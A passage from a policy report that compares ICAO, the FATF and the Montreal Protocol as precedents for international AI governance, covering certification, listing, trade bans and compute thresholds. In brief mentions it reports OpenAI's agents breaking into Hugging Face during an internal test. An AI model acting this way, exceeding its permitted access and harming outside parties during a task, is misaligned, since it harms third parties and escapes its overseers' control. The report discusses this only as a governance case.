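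### Investigation without blame

After an accident, the Convention requires the country where it happened to hold an inquiry. The country that registered the aircraft may send observers and has a right to the findings. ICAO's detailed rules, in Annex 13, also bring in the countries of the airline and the manufacturer, and state that the inquiry's sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts can do that, but ICAO wants their proceedings kept separate from the safety inquiry, because a mechanic who expects the police to read his statement will say less.

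Many aviation authorities also collect reports of mistakes that did no harm. In the United States, pilots and controllers can send these reports to NASA, which removes the names and has no power to punish anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Deliberate or criminal acts are not protected. The authorities learn about near misses that would otherwise have gone unreported.

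Many states have not put this separation into practice. According to ICAO, only 44% of states have set up an independent accident investigation authority, and 41% have measures to keep its work separate from judicial inquiries. Accident investigation is the weakest of the eight areas ICAO audits. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* notes that airlines also complain about late investigation reports, which they worry hold back safety improvements.

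### The Boeing 737 MAX

Mutual recognition depends on trust in the regulator that approves a design. The FAA approves Boeing's designs, and most other countries had long accepted its judgement after limited checks of their own.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft's new MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and if the reading was wrong, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. In an internal analysis that December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the type could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis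 Ababa, killing 157.

The next day China grounded its airlines' aircraft, and Indonesia did the same. FlightGlobal notes that the industry could at first attribute China's decision to politics. On 12 March Singapore banned flights by foreign airlines as well as its own, according to Fortune (2019). Britain, Australia and the European Union's regulator grounded the aircraft that day, although American officials said they saw "no basis" for doing so (Channels TV's *Key dates in the Boeing 737 MAX crisis* (2019)). Canada's transport minister had also resisted a grounding, but on 13 March he cited new data and closed Canadian airspace to the aircraft (Travelweek's *Boeing and the worldwide grounding of the 737 Max*). The FAA grounded it shortly afterwards, citing new evidence of similarities between the two crashes. ICAO had no part in any of these decisions.

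In June the FAA asked a panel of regulators to review its certification of the flight controls. The members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including China's and Indonesia's (Bellamy, 2019). They found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists, who did not know enough about MCAS. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and the panel saw signs that the company had put "undue pressures" on some of them, according to Insurance Journal (2019). Boeing later paid $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the FAA about the software. Reporting without blame depends on candour, and Boeing had apparently concealed the most important information.

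AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that the panel called for improvements to the certification system rather than a complete overhaul. Each state's power to refuse entry had worked well, since regulators overruled the FAA, the world's leading authority, within three days without waiting for an international vote. But none of them had found the flaw before the aircraft entered service, and most went on accepting the FAA's judgement after the first crash. Mutual recognition had spread the FAA's mistake around the world, and 346 people died before regulators reversed it. ICAO's audits could not have warned the regulators, because auditors check whether a regulator has staff and procedures and do not re-examine its decisions about a particular aircraft.

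Other regulators then became more independent. The FAA cleared the modified aircraft in November 2020, but the European regulator did its own review and waited until January 2021. China took longer still, and Boeing's deliveries to Chinese airlines stopped for more than four years, according to The Fiji Times' *Boeing 737 MAX returns to China*. Trade tensions may explain part of that delay. A country can use its right to refuse an unsafe product as leverage in a trade dispute, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is acting over safety or trade.

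### An "ICAO for AI"

In November 2026 the UN Foundation argued in Regroup Playbook that governments looking for a model for AI should consider ICAO as well as the IAEA. It noted that people already use AI in daily life, as they do aviation, whereas governments restricted access to nuclear technology from the start. Following the Chicago example, all countries would negotiate common safety rules and make their systems compatible, but leave export controls and access to compute to bilateral deals and smaller coalitions. Developers could report failures without fear of the reports being used against them in court.

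The idea has support in industry. The essay cites Amodei's call for a "global standards body" and a warning from the International Chamber of Commerce that differing national AI standards are already raising costs. Independent evaluators also need an agreed benchmark to test models against. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* quotes an official of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) who considers technical standards the most practical place to start. The ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking general-purpose models in March 2025.

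Airlines have a stronger reason than AI companies to want common rules. An airline cannot fly an international route unless the destination country lets it land. An AI company can serve users in a hundred countries from one data centre, adapt its product to each country's law and leave a market that asks too much. Different rules cost it money but do not prevent it from operating. Governments also have less control over which AI systems enter their countries than over which aircraft do. Macron's proposed condition on market access resembles a refusal of landing rights, and governments can forbid local firms to buy an AI service, but they cannot keep out a model whose weights anyone can download.

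Mutual recognition would still be useful for AI. If one country's institute had tested a model properly, others could accept the result and use their few specialists for other work. But mutual recognition would require a minimum standard that testers know how to measure, and tests of AI models are not yet exact enough for that. Until they are, governments that accepted another institute's result would be relying on its judgement, much as they relied on the FAA's.

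An air crash is also hard to miss. Investigators can soon identify the aircraft and its manufacturer, and they have the wreckage and flight recorders to examine. Hugging Face, by contrast, announced its break-in before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents. METR's investigation resembled an accident inquiry, except that no treaty required OpenAI to open its records. An equivalent of Annex 13 could require developers to keep logs and show them to investigators from the victim's country. Harm that builds up slowly, such as subtle errors in code that a model writes for thousands of companies, might never prompt an inquiry.

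This makes companies' own reports even more valuable for AI than for aviation. A no-blame system could encourage them, but it would need more of aviation's law than the essay mentions. A separate treaty requires airlines to compensate the families of dead passengers up to a fixed sum without proof of fault, so families can still receive money when an inquiry blames nobody. Victims of AI incidents have no such guarantee. If governments protected developers' reports from use in court and changed nothing else, they could make it harder for victims to win compensation.

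The proposed split between safety and commerce also suits AI less well. Routes and fares have little bearing on whether an aircraft is safe, so diplomats could put them aside in 1944. In AI, the compute a company can obtain affects how capable its models become, and competition affects how long it tests them before release. A body that left compute and competition to others could still standardise tests and incident reports, but it could do little about the pace of development. If it copied the Convention's exemption for state aircraft, it would also have no authority over military AI.

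ICAO also had national regulators to work with, though its audits show that they remain uneven after 80 years. The United States has no regulator like the FAA that must certify frontier models before release. An ICAO for AI could write a standard for such certification, but other countries would have no American certificate to recognise until Congress created a regulator to issue one.

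## The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes the international rules against money laundering. Unlike ICAO, it has no founding treaty. It began with a short paragraph in the declaration of a G7 summit in July 1989. It sends no inspectors into banks, yet about 200 countries and territories have promised to apply its rules. Robert Trager (2026), who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, argued in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December that governments could build a similar body for AI within months.

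### Quick to start, slow to punish

Money laundering means passing the proceeds of crime through banks or businesses until they look like honest income. In 1989 the G7 governments mainly had drug money in mind. Strict rules in one country achieved little if traffickers could deposit their cash across the border. The 16 founding members were the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other rich countries, including Switzerland and Luxembourg, according to Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*

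Within a year the members had agreed on forty Recommendations, including that governments make money laundering a crime and require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. The Recommendations are not binding under international law; each government writes them into its own laws. The FATF can therefore change them without waiting for parliaments to ratify a treaty. In late October 2001, about seven weeks after the 11 September attacks, it adopted eight more on the financing of terrorism, whereas ICAO usually needs about two years for a new standard.

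The FATF took much longer to gain any means of punishing countries. In 2000, eleven years after its founding, it threatened to suspend Austria, one of its founders, for allowing anonymous savings accounts, and Austria abolished them. That June it published its first list of uncooperative countries, which named 15, including Russia, Israel and Panama. Russia passed a law against money laundering, came off the list in 2002 and joined the organisation in 2003. The FATF now has 40 members, including every major financial centre, according to Trager. Governments could probably found an AI body as quickly as he expects, but the FATF's history suggests that they would wait much longer before letting it punish anyone.

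### How a country gets on a list

Experts from other countries periodically assess each government in a "mutual evaluation". They grade its laws against each Recommendation and separately grade its results on 11 outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict launderers and whether courts confiscate their money. Like ICAO's auditors, the assessors judge governments and leave those governments to supervise companies. A new round, which gives more weight to results than before, began in late 2025 and will last nearly six years.

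The FATF can place a country with serious gaps on one of two lists. The grey list is for governments that are carrying out an agreed plan to fix the problems under closer monitoring, and the blacklist is for those that are not cooperating. In February 2021 the grey list had 19 countries and territories, and the blacklist had two, Iran and North Korea (Kida and Paetzold, 2021, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*). The FATF added Myanmar to the blacklist in 2022. FATF members can also be grey-listed, as Iceland, Turkey and South Africa have been.

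The FATF asks governments to make their banks apply extra checks to business with blacklisted countries, and sometimes to take harsher measures. Grey-listing carries no formal restrictions, but it can still hurt a country because of the way banks move dollars.

A Jamaican bank that wants to pay an American supplier normally sends the money through an account at a large New York bank, known as its correspondent. The New York bank has to know whose money it is handling, and American authorities can fine it heavily if it doesn't. In 2012, HSBC paid $1.9 billion over failures that had let Mexican drug cartels launder money. When Jamaica goes on the grey list, the New York bank has to spend more on checking Jamaican payments. It may decide that the account no longer earns enough to justify the cost and risk, and close it. The political scientist Julia Morse calls this "market enforcement", because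 banks and investors punish the country without a government ordering them to.

### What the lists cost

Kida and Paetzold, writing for the International Monetary Fund, tried to measure how grey-listing affected capital inflows to emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017. Countries on the grey list often have other troubles that scare investors away, so a simple comparison with unlisted countries would overstate the list's effect. They started with 2,842 variables that might matter, such as exchange rates, credit ratings and American interest rates, along with many combinations of them. An algorithm selected those that helped predict either capital inflows or grey-listing. They then used a standard regression to estimate the effect of grey-listing with those variables held constant.

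Inflows of foreign capital fell by an average of 7.6% of quarterly GDP around the time of grey-listing, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.6% to 10.5%. In a country that produces $100 billion a year, foreigners would bring in about $1.9 billion less per quarter. One in four emerging economies in the sample had a larger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis.

The estimate is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. Grey-listings make up only 0.7% of the observations and come from 28 countries. The estimate also ranges from 4.8% with the shortest window of quarters around the announcement to 8.2% with the longest. Some of the missing money may have gone through informal channels, though Kida and Paetzold found too little there to explain the fall.

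Lagarda and Verastegui, at the Inter-American Development Bank, found a much smaller effect of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million in the same example. Their estimate may be lower partly because they tried to isolate the effect of the formal listing, and banks often start to withdraw while the evaluation is still under way. Inflows recovered by only 40% to 70% after a country left the list, probably because banks are slow to reopen relationships they have closed.

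Earlier studies reached different results. Kudrle found little effect on 38 tax havens, while Morse found that grey-listing reduced growth in bank inflows by 15–16%, according to Kida and Paetzold's review, though her sample had only ten grey-listed countries. Collin and colleagues used records of international bank payments and found 7–10% fewer payments into grey-listed countries but no consistent change in payments out, which would make sense if foreign banks are the ones pulling back. Overall, the evidence supports a real cost of uncertain size that falls mainly on emerging and developing economies.

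Governments can fear the economic harm of grey-listing without knowing its exact size. La Trobe University (2024) studied these economic effects for the German development agency and noted that businesses and civil society groups had used the threat of harm to press governments into complying.

### Better laws and the same crime

The pressure has changed laws. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) reports that 76% of countries complied with the forty Recommendations by 2022, up from 36% in 2012. The paper adds that it is hard to tell whether the better laws have reduced money laundering, because trends are hard to measure.

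The limited evidence available suggests that the rules work poorly. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system. The policy researcher Ronald Pol argued in 2020 that the whole anti-laundering effort had almost no effect on criminals' finances and cost far more than it recovered. These estimates are rough and don't measure how many crimes the rules deterred. But nobody has produced good evidence of a large effect, and Lagarda and Verastegui warn against taking their results as a sign that crime fell.

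Between 2007 and 2015, about 200 billion euros in largely suspicious payments flowed through the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank. Denmark had been an FATF member since the early 1990s and had most of the required laws, but its supervisors had not used them well. For this reason, the FATF now puts more weight on results, though an outside team visiting for two or three weeks can still miss what a national supervisor missed for years.

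Listing also harms poor countries unfairly. Lagarda and Verastegui cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that it can trap these countries in a cycle of superficial compliance, and De Koker and colleagues, who link grey-listing to lower development aid and lending. A small country may pass a law that it has no staff to apply, stay on the list because the law does not work, and lose money that might have paid for the staff. The FATF has partly accepted this complaint. Since 2024 it has focused its listing process on its own members, rich countries, and places with large financial sectors, and it gives the least developed countries more time.

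### Russia's suspension

On 24 February 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the FATF suspended Russia's membership, the first time it had suspended a member. Russia lost its seat at meetings but still has to follow the Recommendations, and it kept its place in the FATF's regional partner body for Eurasia.

Ukraine also wanted the FATF to blacklist Russia, and the members declined in 2023 and 2024. One difficulty was that the lists are supposed to address weak financial controls, not wars, and assessors had rated Russia's laws fairly well in 2019. Another was that the FATF works by consensus, so a few determined members can stop a listing. In February 2018 China, Turkey and Saudi Arabia held up the grey-listing of Pakistan, which went ahead only after China and Saudi Arabia dropped their objections.

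A listing would probably have added little anyway. Western governments had already frozen Russia's foreign reserves and cut its largest banks off from dollars and euros, so most banks that cared about American fines had left Russia. The 2000 listing had worked because Russia wanted to join the Western financial system at the time.

### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and colleagues based their 2023 proposal for an International AI Organization on the FATF and on the UN bodies for aviation and shipping. It would certify countries, and national regulators would deal with the companies. To earn a certificate, a government would have to license three things:

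- the development and release of models trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10^24 operations (a hundredth of the threshold Belfield prefers);
- companies that train models above some amount of compute;
- data centres above a certain size, such as 1,000 advanced chips, which could not serve unlicensed companies or projects.

Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, or to sell those countries chips and other inputs. Governments often sign agreements and then lack the will to punish those who break them, so Trager and colleagues would make these trade bans a condition of certification. A government that wanted to keep trading with an uncertified partner would have to risk its own certificate or persuade the other members to change the rules. Trager and colleagues admit that this arrangement could collapse, since the departure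 of one or two large markets might lead others to leave.

The proposal addresses the fear of leaks well, because American inspectors would look at American models and Chinese inspectors at Chinese ones. The international staff would see mainly laws, procedures and evidence that regulators apply them. Small countries without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor their companies. It is harder to see how the import ban would work, because a customs officer cannot tell which AI model helped to design a toy or write the software in a car. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. They also think the bans could survive a challenge under world trade law, especially if they follow an agreed international standard, because that law allows measures needed for safety or national security.

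Trager's article of December 2026 keeps this design and adapts it to that year's events. Ministers or a summit would found the body by declaration, as the G7 founded the task force in 1989. Its standards could forbid models that pose serious biological risks, require outside evaluations, and allow AI systems to develop their successors only under strict supervision, with the ability to stop them. Trager writes that the staff could learn whether the United States requires companies to report incidents by reading American laws and executive orders, without visiting California. They could also collect data from the companies that supply computing power.

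Reviewing a country's laws is easy, but good laws were not enough in Denmark. A country could require outside evaluations and then accept a careless one, and in AI a single bad evaluation might matter more than thousands of badly checked bank transfers. Data from computing suppliers would be a better check, since a supplier can see that a large training run took place even if the regulator did not ask about it.

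### Chips, cloud services and markets in place of dollars

Trager's plan would use access to the AI supply chain to put pressure on countries, as the FATF uses access to dollar payments. The Netherlands could withhold chip-making machines from a listed country, Germany optical equipment, South Korea memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan chip-making materials. Members could also cut off access to the best models and to cloud computing (computing power rented in someone else's data centre).

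These measures work at very different speeds. A bank can stop a payment the same afternoon, but a ban on chip sales leaves the target with every chip it already has. A country that would otherwise have doubled its computing power in a year would end that year under a perfect ban with half of what it had planned, and it could still train large models. Cloud services are closer to dollar payments, because the supplier provides them continuously and can switch them off. A small country that rents its computing power from Amazon or Microsoft would feel the effects of a ban within a day.

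The private companies would also have different motives. A New York bank loses very little by closing an account in Jamaica and could be fined for keeping it, whereas a chip company loses a great deal when it gives up a government or a giant data centre as a customer. Chip and cloud companies would therefore lobby against listings and look for ways around them, unless governments were ready to impose fines as large as those banks face. The United States could impose such fines most easily, since most of the important sellers are American.

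### Who could list the United States or China?

American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10%, according to a separate article in Foreign Affairs. An organisation with both countries as members could list either one only if both agreed, or at least didn't object. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for its rules on who owns companies, but did not put it on the grey list. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners, but the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025. An AI body seems unlikely to be stricter with the United States.

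Without the two powers as members, the others could list them freely and would still have some strong leverage. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, cannot make them without Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. But Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands almost certainly would not impose a chip embargo on the United States, because they rely on it for their defence and their companies rely on American customers. Dutch chip-making machines also contain American parts, which gives Washington some control over where they go.

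Market access is the more realistic threat. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, together with the European Union, to admit AI products to their combined markets only after safety tests and independent audits. American AI companies would lose revenue if they refused, and they might then ask their own government to join, as American chemical manufacturers did in 1997. The importing countries would suffer too, because their businesses would lose some of the best models. The United States could also retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to American companies.

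China has less to fear from a listing than its need for chips suggests, because it already faces American export controls unrelated to any safety standard. A promise of more chips in return for certification might tempt it, but only if the American government were willing to tie chip sales to safety. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds (Babic and Wong, 2026). Selling access for a fee leaves the US with less to offer China in return for meeting a safety standard.

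Trager thinks both countries would probably join, particularly if their trading partners did. He may be right, since each would want a say in the standards and neither would expect the body to list it. In 2023 he and his colleagues were more guarded, because they thought the great powers' interests in AI partly conflict. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggested that just a few major players could start the regime and let trade draw in the rest.

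An AI body modelled on the FATF would have most influence over countries that want to host frontier AI but depend on others for the equipment. Without one, a company facing strict rules in the United States and Europe might move its riskiest training to a country with cheap electricity and no regulator, much as drug money once moved to lenient banks. The United Arab Emirates is building very large data centres with American chips. The FATF put the country on its grey list in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024, after it had tightened its financial controls. A threat to its chip supply would probably be at least as effective in getting it to comply with AI rules.

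## The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the clearest case of governments jointly making private companies give up profitable products. The main products were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and cleaning fluids. CFCs were cheap, non-flammable and non-toxic, but they destroyed the ozone in the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation.

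### From hypothesis to treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the hypothesis that CFCs destroy ozone in the stratosphere. CFCs last long enough to drift up there, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a free oxygen atom and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules this way. At the time, nobody had observed this happening in the stratosphere.

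A few governments acted on the hypothesis alone. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. The European Community, whose producers exported heavily, did much less. By the mid-1980s, growth in other uses of CFCs had offset much of the reduction.

Governments adopted the Vienna Convention on 22 March 1985, according to *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. The convention committed its members to research and cooperation but did not limit any chemicals. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%, a loss known as the "ozone hole".

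Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Protocol on 16 September 1987, when the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole was still unknown. Research aircraft were flying into the hole that month, and an expert panel did not firmly attribute it to CFCs until March 1988. The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later wrote that delegates had deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because nobody could yet explain it. The hole surely made the public more anxious, but the formal case for the treaty rested on a forecast of ozone loss. Afina and Lewis objected in 2023 that there was no hard evidence of catastrophic risk from AI, but the Protocol suggests that governments do not always need to wait for such evidence.

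Governments took 13 years to get from the hypothesis to a treaty. Universal membership took another 22, until Timor-Leste ratified in September 2009. In October 2016, members meeting in Kigali extended the Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced many of the older gases. HFCs do not harm ozone, but they warm the climate strongly.

### Limits, money and trade

The original treaty required rich countries to freeze their consumption of CFCs (production plus imports, minus exports), cut it by 20%, and then cut it by half by the end of the 1990s. The treaty weights each gas by its ozone depletion potential, the damage a tonne does compared with a tonne of CFC-11, a gas used in foam. CFC-113, a solvent, has a potential of 0.8, so a country that gave up 1,000 tonnes of it could use 800 more tonnes of CFC-11. Governments could therefore start with whichever uses were cheapest to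 replace.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the controlled chemicals per person a year got ten more years to comply. China and India stayed out at first because they expected to have to buy expensive substitutes from the countries that had caused the damage. They joined after a 1990 meeting in London created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's Executive Committee, and UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of the projects (World Meteorological Organization, *Expanding the Watch*).

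In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the Protocol's fund over the next three years, nearly half of it left over from earlier rounds, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The previous round was $965 million. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated that developing countries would need at least $1.23 billion, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Guterres's proposed AI fund would pay for computing and skills, whereas the Protocol's fund pays countries to comply with limits.

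Members also stopped buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later stopped selling to them. A country could not easily stay out and become the world's supplier, because its market shrank whenever another country joined. The treaty also asked members to consider banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards washed in CFC solvent. In 1993 they decided the ban was not feasible, because a finished board does not show how the factory cleaned it. The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose for goods made with AI has the same weakness.

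The protocol's members set up technical panels to find out where companies could replace ozone-depleting chemicals, and included engineers from the industries concerned. An electronics company would have struggled to claim that a change was impossible after its competitors' engineers had explained how they made it. There was a clear risk of bias, because the engineers often worked for firms that stood to gain or lose from the panels' advice. But officials without industrial experience would have had to rely on what companies told them.

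### Tightening limits without a new treaty

The 1987 limits were too weak to save the ozone layer, and members have repeatedly tightened them through a procedure called "adjustment". If the treaty already covers a substance, a meeting of the members can cut the permitted amount or bring the deadline forward. Members are supposed to seek consensus first. If that fails, two thirds of those voting can decide, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The Protocol text quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* makes these decisions "binding on all Parties", normally six months after members receive formal notice. The decisions don't need ratification by national parliaments, and they bind even countries that voted against them.

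The first adjustment turned the 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000. Members adopted it in London on 29 June 1990, and it took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). In 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries to 1996. Some adjustments are very small. In 1995 members lowered the cap on HCFCs, transitional substitutes that do some damage to ozone, by changing "three point one" to "two point eight" in the formula, according to *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*.

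Controlling a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment took more than two years to come into force, and WMO counted 164 ratifications among the treaty's 198 members.

Suppose an AI treaty required a licence for training runs above a certain amount of compute, and algorithms improved threefold a year, as in the earlier example. If governments agreed to lower the threshold and the change took effect as quickly as the London adjustment, the compute needed for a given ability would have halved in the meantime. If it took as long as the Kigali Amendment, the compute needed would have fallen to about an eleventh, and the new threshold might be useless by the time it became law. ICAO's standards also take effect without ratification, but governments can opt out of them, and the FATF's are not legally binding, so the Protocol is the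 best precedent for binding rules that can be changed quickly.

Governments accepted this loss of control because it was narrow. Each had already agreed to restrict the substances, so a vote could only make it go further or faster. An AI treaty could use the same procedure to lower a compute threshold or shorten the deadline for reporting an incident, but covering a danger that its drafters had not foreseen would probably require an amendment. The United States might also resist. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to treat a later decision by the protocol's members, on exemptions for a pesticide, as binding American law, partly because of constitutional doubts about giving lawmaking power to an international body. The members' decision was not an adjustment, but the same doubts could arise over an AI treaty that let its members change its limits by vote.

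### What the Protocol has achieved

Countries have phased out 99.5% of the ozone-depleting substances that the Protocol controls, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The UN's 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. In November 2026, The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* gave the 2070s as the date for the ozone hole's recovery, though the full text of the next assessment was not yet out.

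The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery. The hole was one of the weakest in decades in 2025, according to WMO (2026), and the seventh largest in 48 years of records in 2026. NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes the size of the 2026 hole to unusually strong polar winds. A NASA ozone scientist estimated that it would have been about 10 to 20% larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their peak level of 2000. In a 2009 simulation of a world without the treaty, in which CFC production kept growing, two thirds of the world's ozone had disappeared by 2065.

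The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would leak. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the leakage at about 3.6% and estimated that it could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. AI companies might ask for a similar exemption for models they use only internally, on the assumption that these do no harm outside the company. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

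### Illegal CFC-11 in eastern China

The protocol required every member to stop making CFC-11 by 2010. Governments report their own production, and their reports showed almost none. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues announced that someone was apparently making it again.

Montzka's team calculated emissions from measurements of the atmosphere. The atmosphere contained roughly 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11, and sunlight breaks down about 2% of it a year, or about 110,000 tonnes. If the total falls by less than that, new emissions must be replacing some of the loss. Some emissions always come from old foam and refrigerators, but these should decline as the equipment disappears. The team found that annual emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, after 2012. Concentrations in the northern hemisphere had also risen relative to those in the south, and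 readings in Hawaii suggested that the additional emissions came from eastern Asia.

Stations on the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma narrowed the search. They recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from certain directions, and scientists used weather models to trace the air back to its source. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues reported that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before 2013, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency had contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies admitted to using CFC-11, largely because it was cheaper.

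China stepped up inspections and prosecutions, and by 2019 emissions from the region had fallen back to their earlier level. Other governments did not have to impose sanctions. China had little reason to protect small firms that were breaking its own laws, and it could no longer plausibly deny the emissions. The Protocol generally treats breaches as problems to fix. When Russia could not meet the 1996 deadline, for example, other governments helped pay to close its CFC factories.

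The success also depended on where the stations happened to be. Scientists never located much of the remaining increase because large parts of the world have no station nearby. In November 2026 members discussed building more but could not agree on how to do it. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing. There is already another unexplained gap between the emissions countries report and what scientists measure in the air, this time for HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas. Members responded by encouraging governments to share data voluntarily and asking for more research.

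### Why the companies gave way

A few chemical companies produced nearly all the world's CFCs, which made the ban much easier to negotiate and supervise. DuPont, the largest, produced about a quarter of them. It had resisted regulation for a decade, and around 1980 it cut back its research on substitutes because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs remained legal.

In 1986 DuPont changed its position and supported international limits on CFCs. It said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. But on 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, after the expert panel blamed CFCs for the ozone hole, the company announced that it would stop making them.

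Some writers conclude that DuPont wanted the treaty so that it could sell more expensive products, and European officials suspected this at the time, but it can only be part of the explanation. In 1987 the main substitutes were still undergoing safety tests and nobody was producing them on a large scale, so DuPont was taking a considerable risk. But CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it could reasonably expect to keep many of its CFC customers. The treaty's deadlines then gave every producer a reason to build factories for the substitutes. Many users did without the substitutes, for instance by cleaning electronics with water.

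The American government also had an unusually favourable estimate of costs and benefits. The Environmental Protection Agency calculated that the Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion by 2165, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. The estimate depended on valuing the lives of people not yet born, but even a tenth of the estimated benefits would have greatly exceeded the costs. The United States therefore had good reason to act whatever others did, and could press other countries to join without seeming to bluff.

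None of these explanations seems sufficient on its own. Concentrated production made the treaty practical, and the health estimates gave the US government a strong reason to lead. The prospect of substitutes probably mattered most to the companies, because it let them stop opposing the treaty without leaving the business.

### Giving up a product without a substitute

Frontier AI has no more producers than CFCs did, and its supply chain is narrower. If a few governments agreed on limits, the number of firms they had to deal with would be manageable.

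AI companies would have much more to lose. DuPont could give up CFCs, which brought in 2% of its revenue, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell little apart from frontier AI. People who bought refrigerators did not care which gas was inside, but people who pay for a better AI model want its abilities, and sometimes the useful ability is also the dangerous one. For example, a model that finds security flaws for a bank can also find them for a thief. The Protocol is a better precedent for abilities with little commercial value, such as detailed help with making a biological weapon. Companies could remove these and still sell nearly everything else, although they would have to pay for the work and show that it was effective.

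AI also lacks an equivalent of ozone depletion potential. Governments could negotiate over CFCs because they agreed on how much damage a tonne of each gas did, and could add the tonnes together. Nobody can say how much harm a given training run will do. Compute is easy to count, but two models trained with the same amount can be very unequal in danger. No government has a widely accepted estimate that the benefits of limiting AI are 170 times the costs, and the economic gains from AI would count heavily against limits.

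The ten-year delay for developing countries would also be hard to copy for AI. Some of them increased their use of CFCs in the 1990s, which was tolerable because the damage depended on the world's total and rich countries were cutting much more. A dangerous AI model could do harm wherever it was trained, so limits elsewhere would give little protection against one trained in a country with ten extra years to comply.

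The hardest part of the Protocol to reproduce for AI is the way outsiders detected illegal production of CFC-11. The gas spread through the air, so scientists in Hawaii and South Korea could detect it without China's permission. A data centre's heat and electricity use may reveal its location, but it releases nothing comparable that would show other countries it is training a banned model. Even with the gas as evidence, it took about five years to discover the illegal production and another year to locate much of it. The ozone layer could survive that delay because each year's emissions added only a little to what was already in the air, but an AI system could do serious damage within days.

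## The climate panel and the UN's scientific panel on AI

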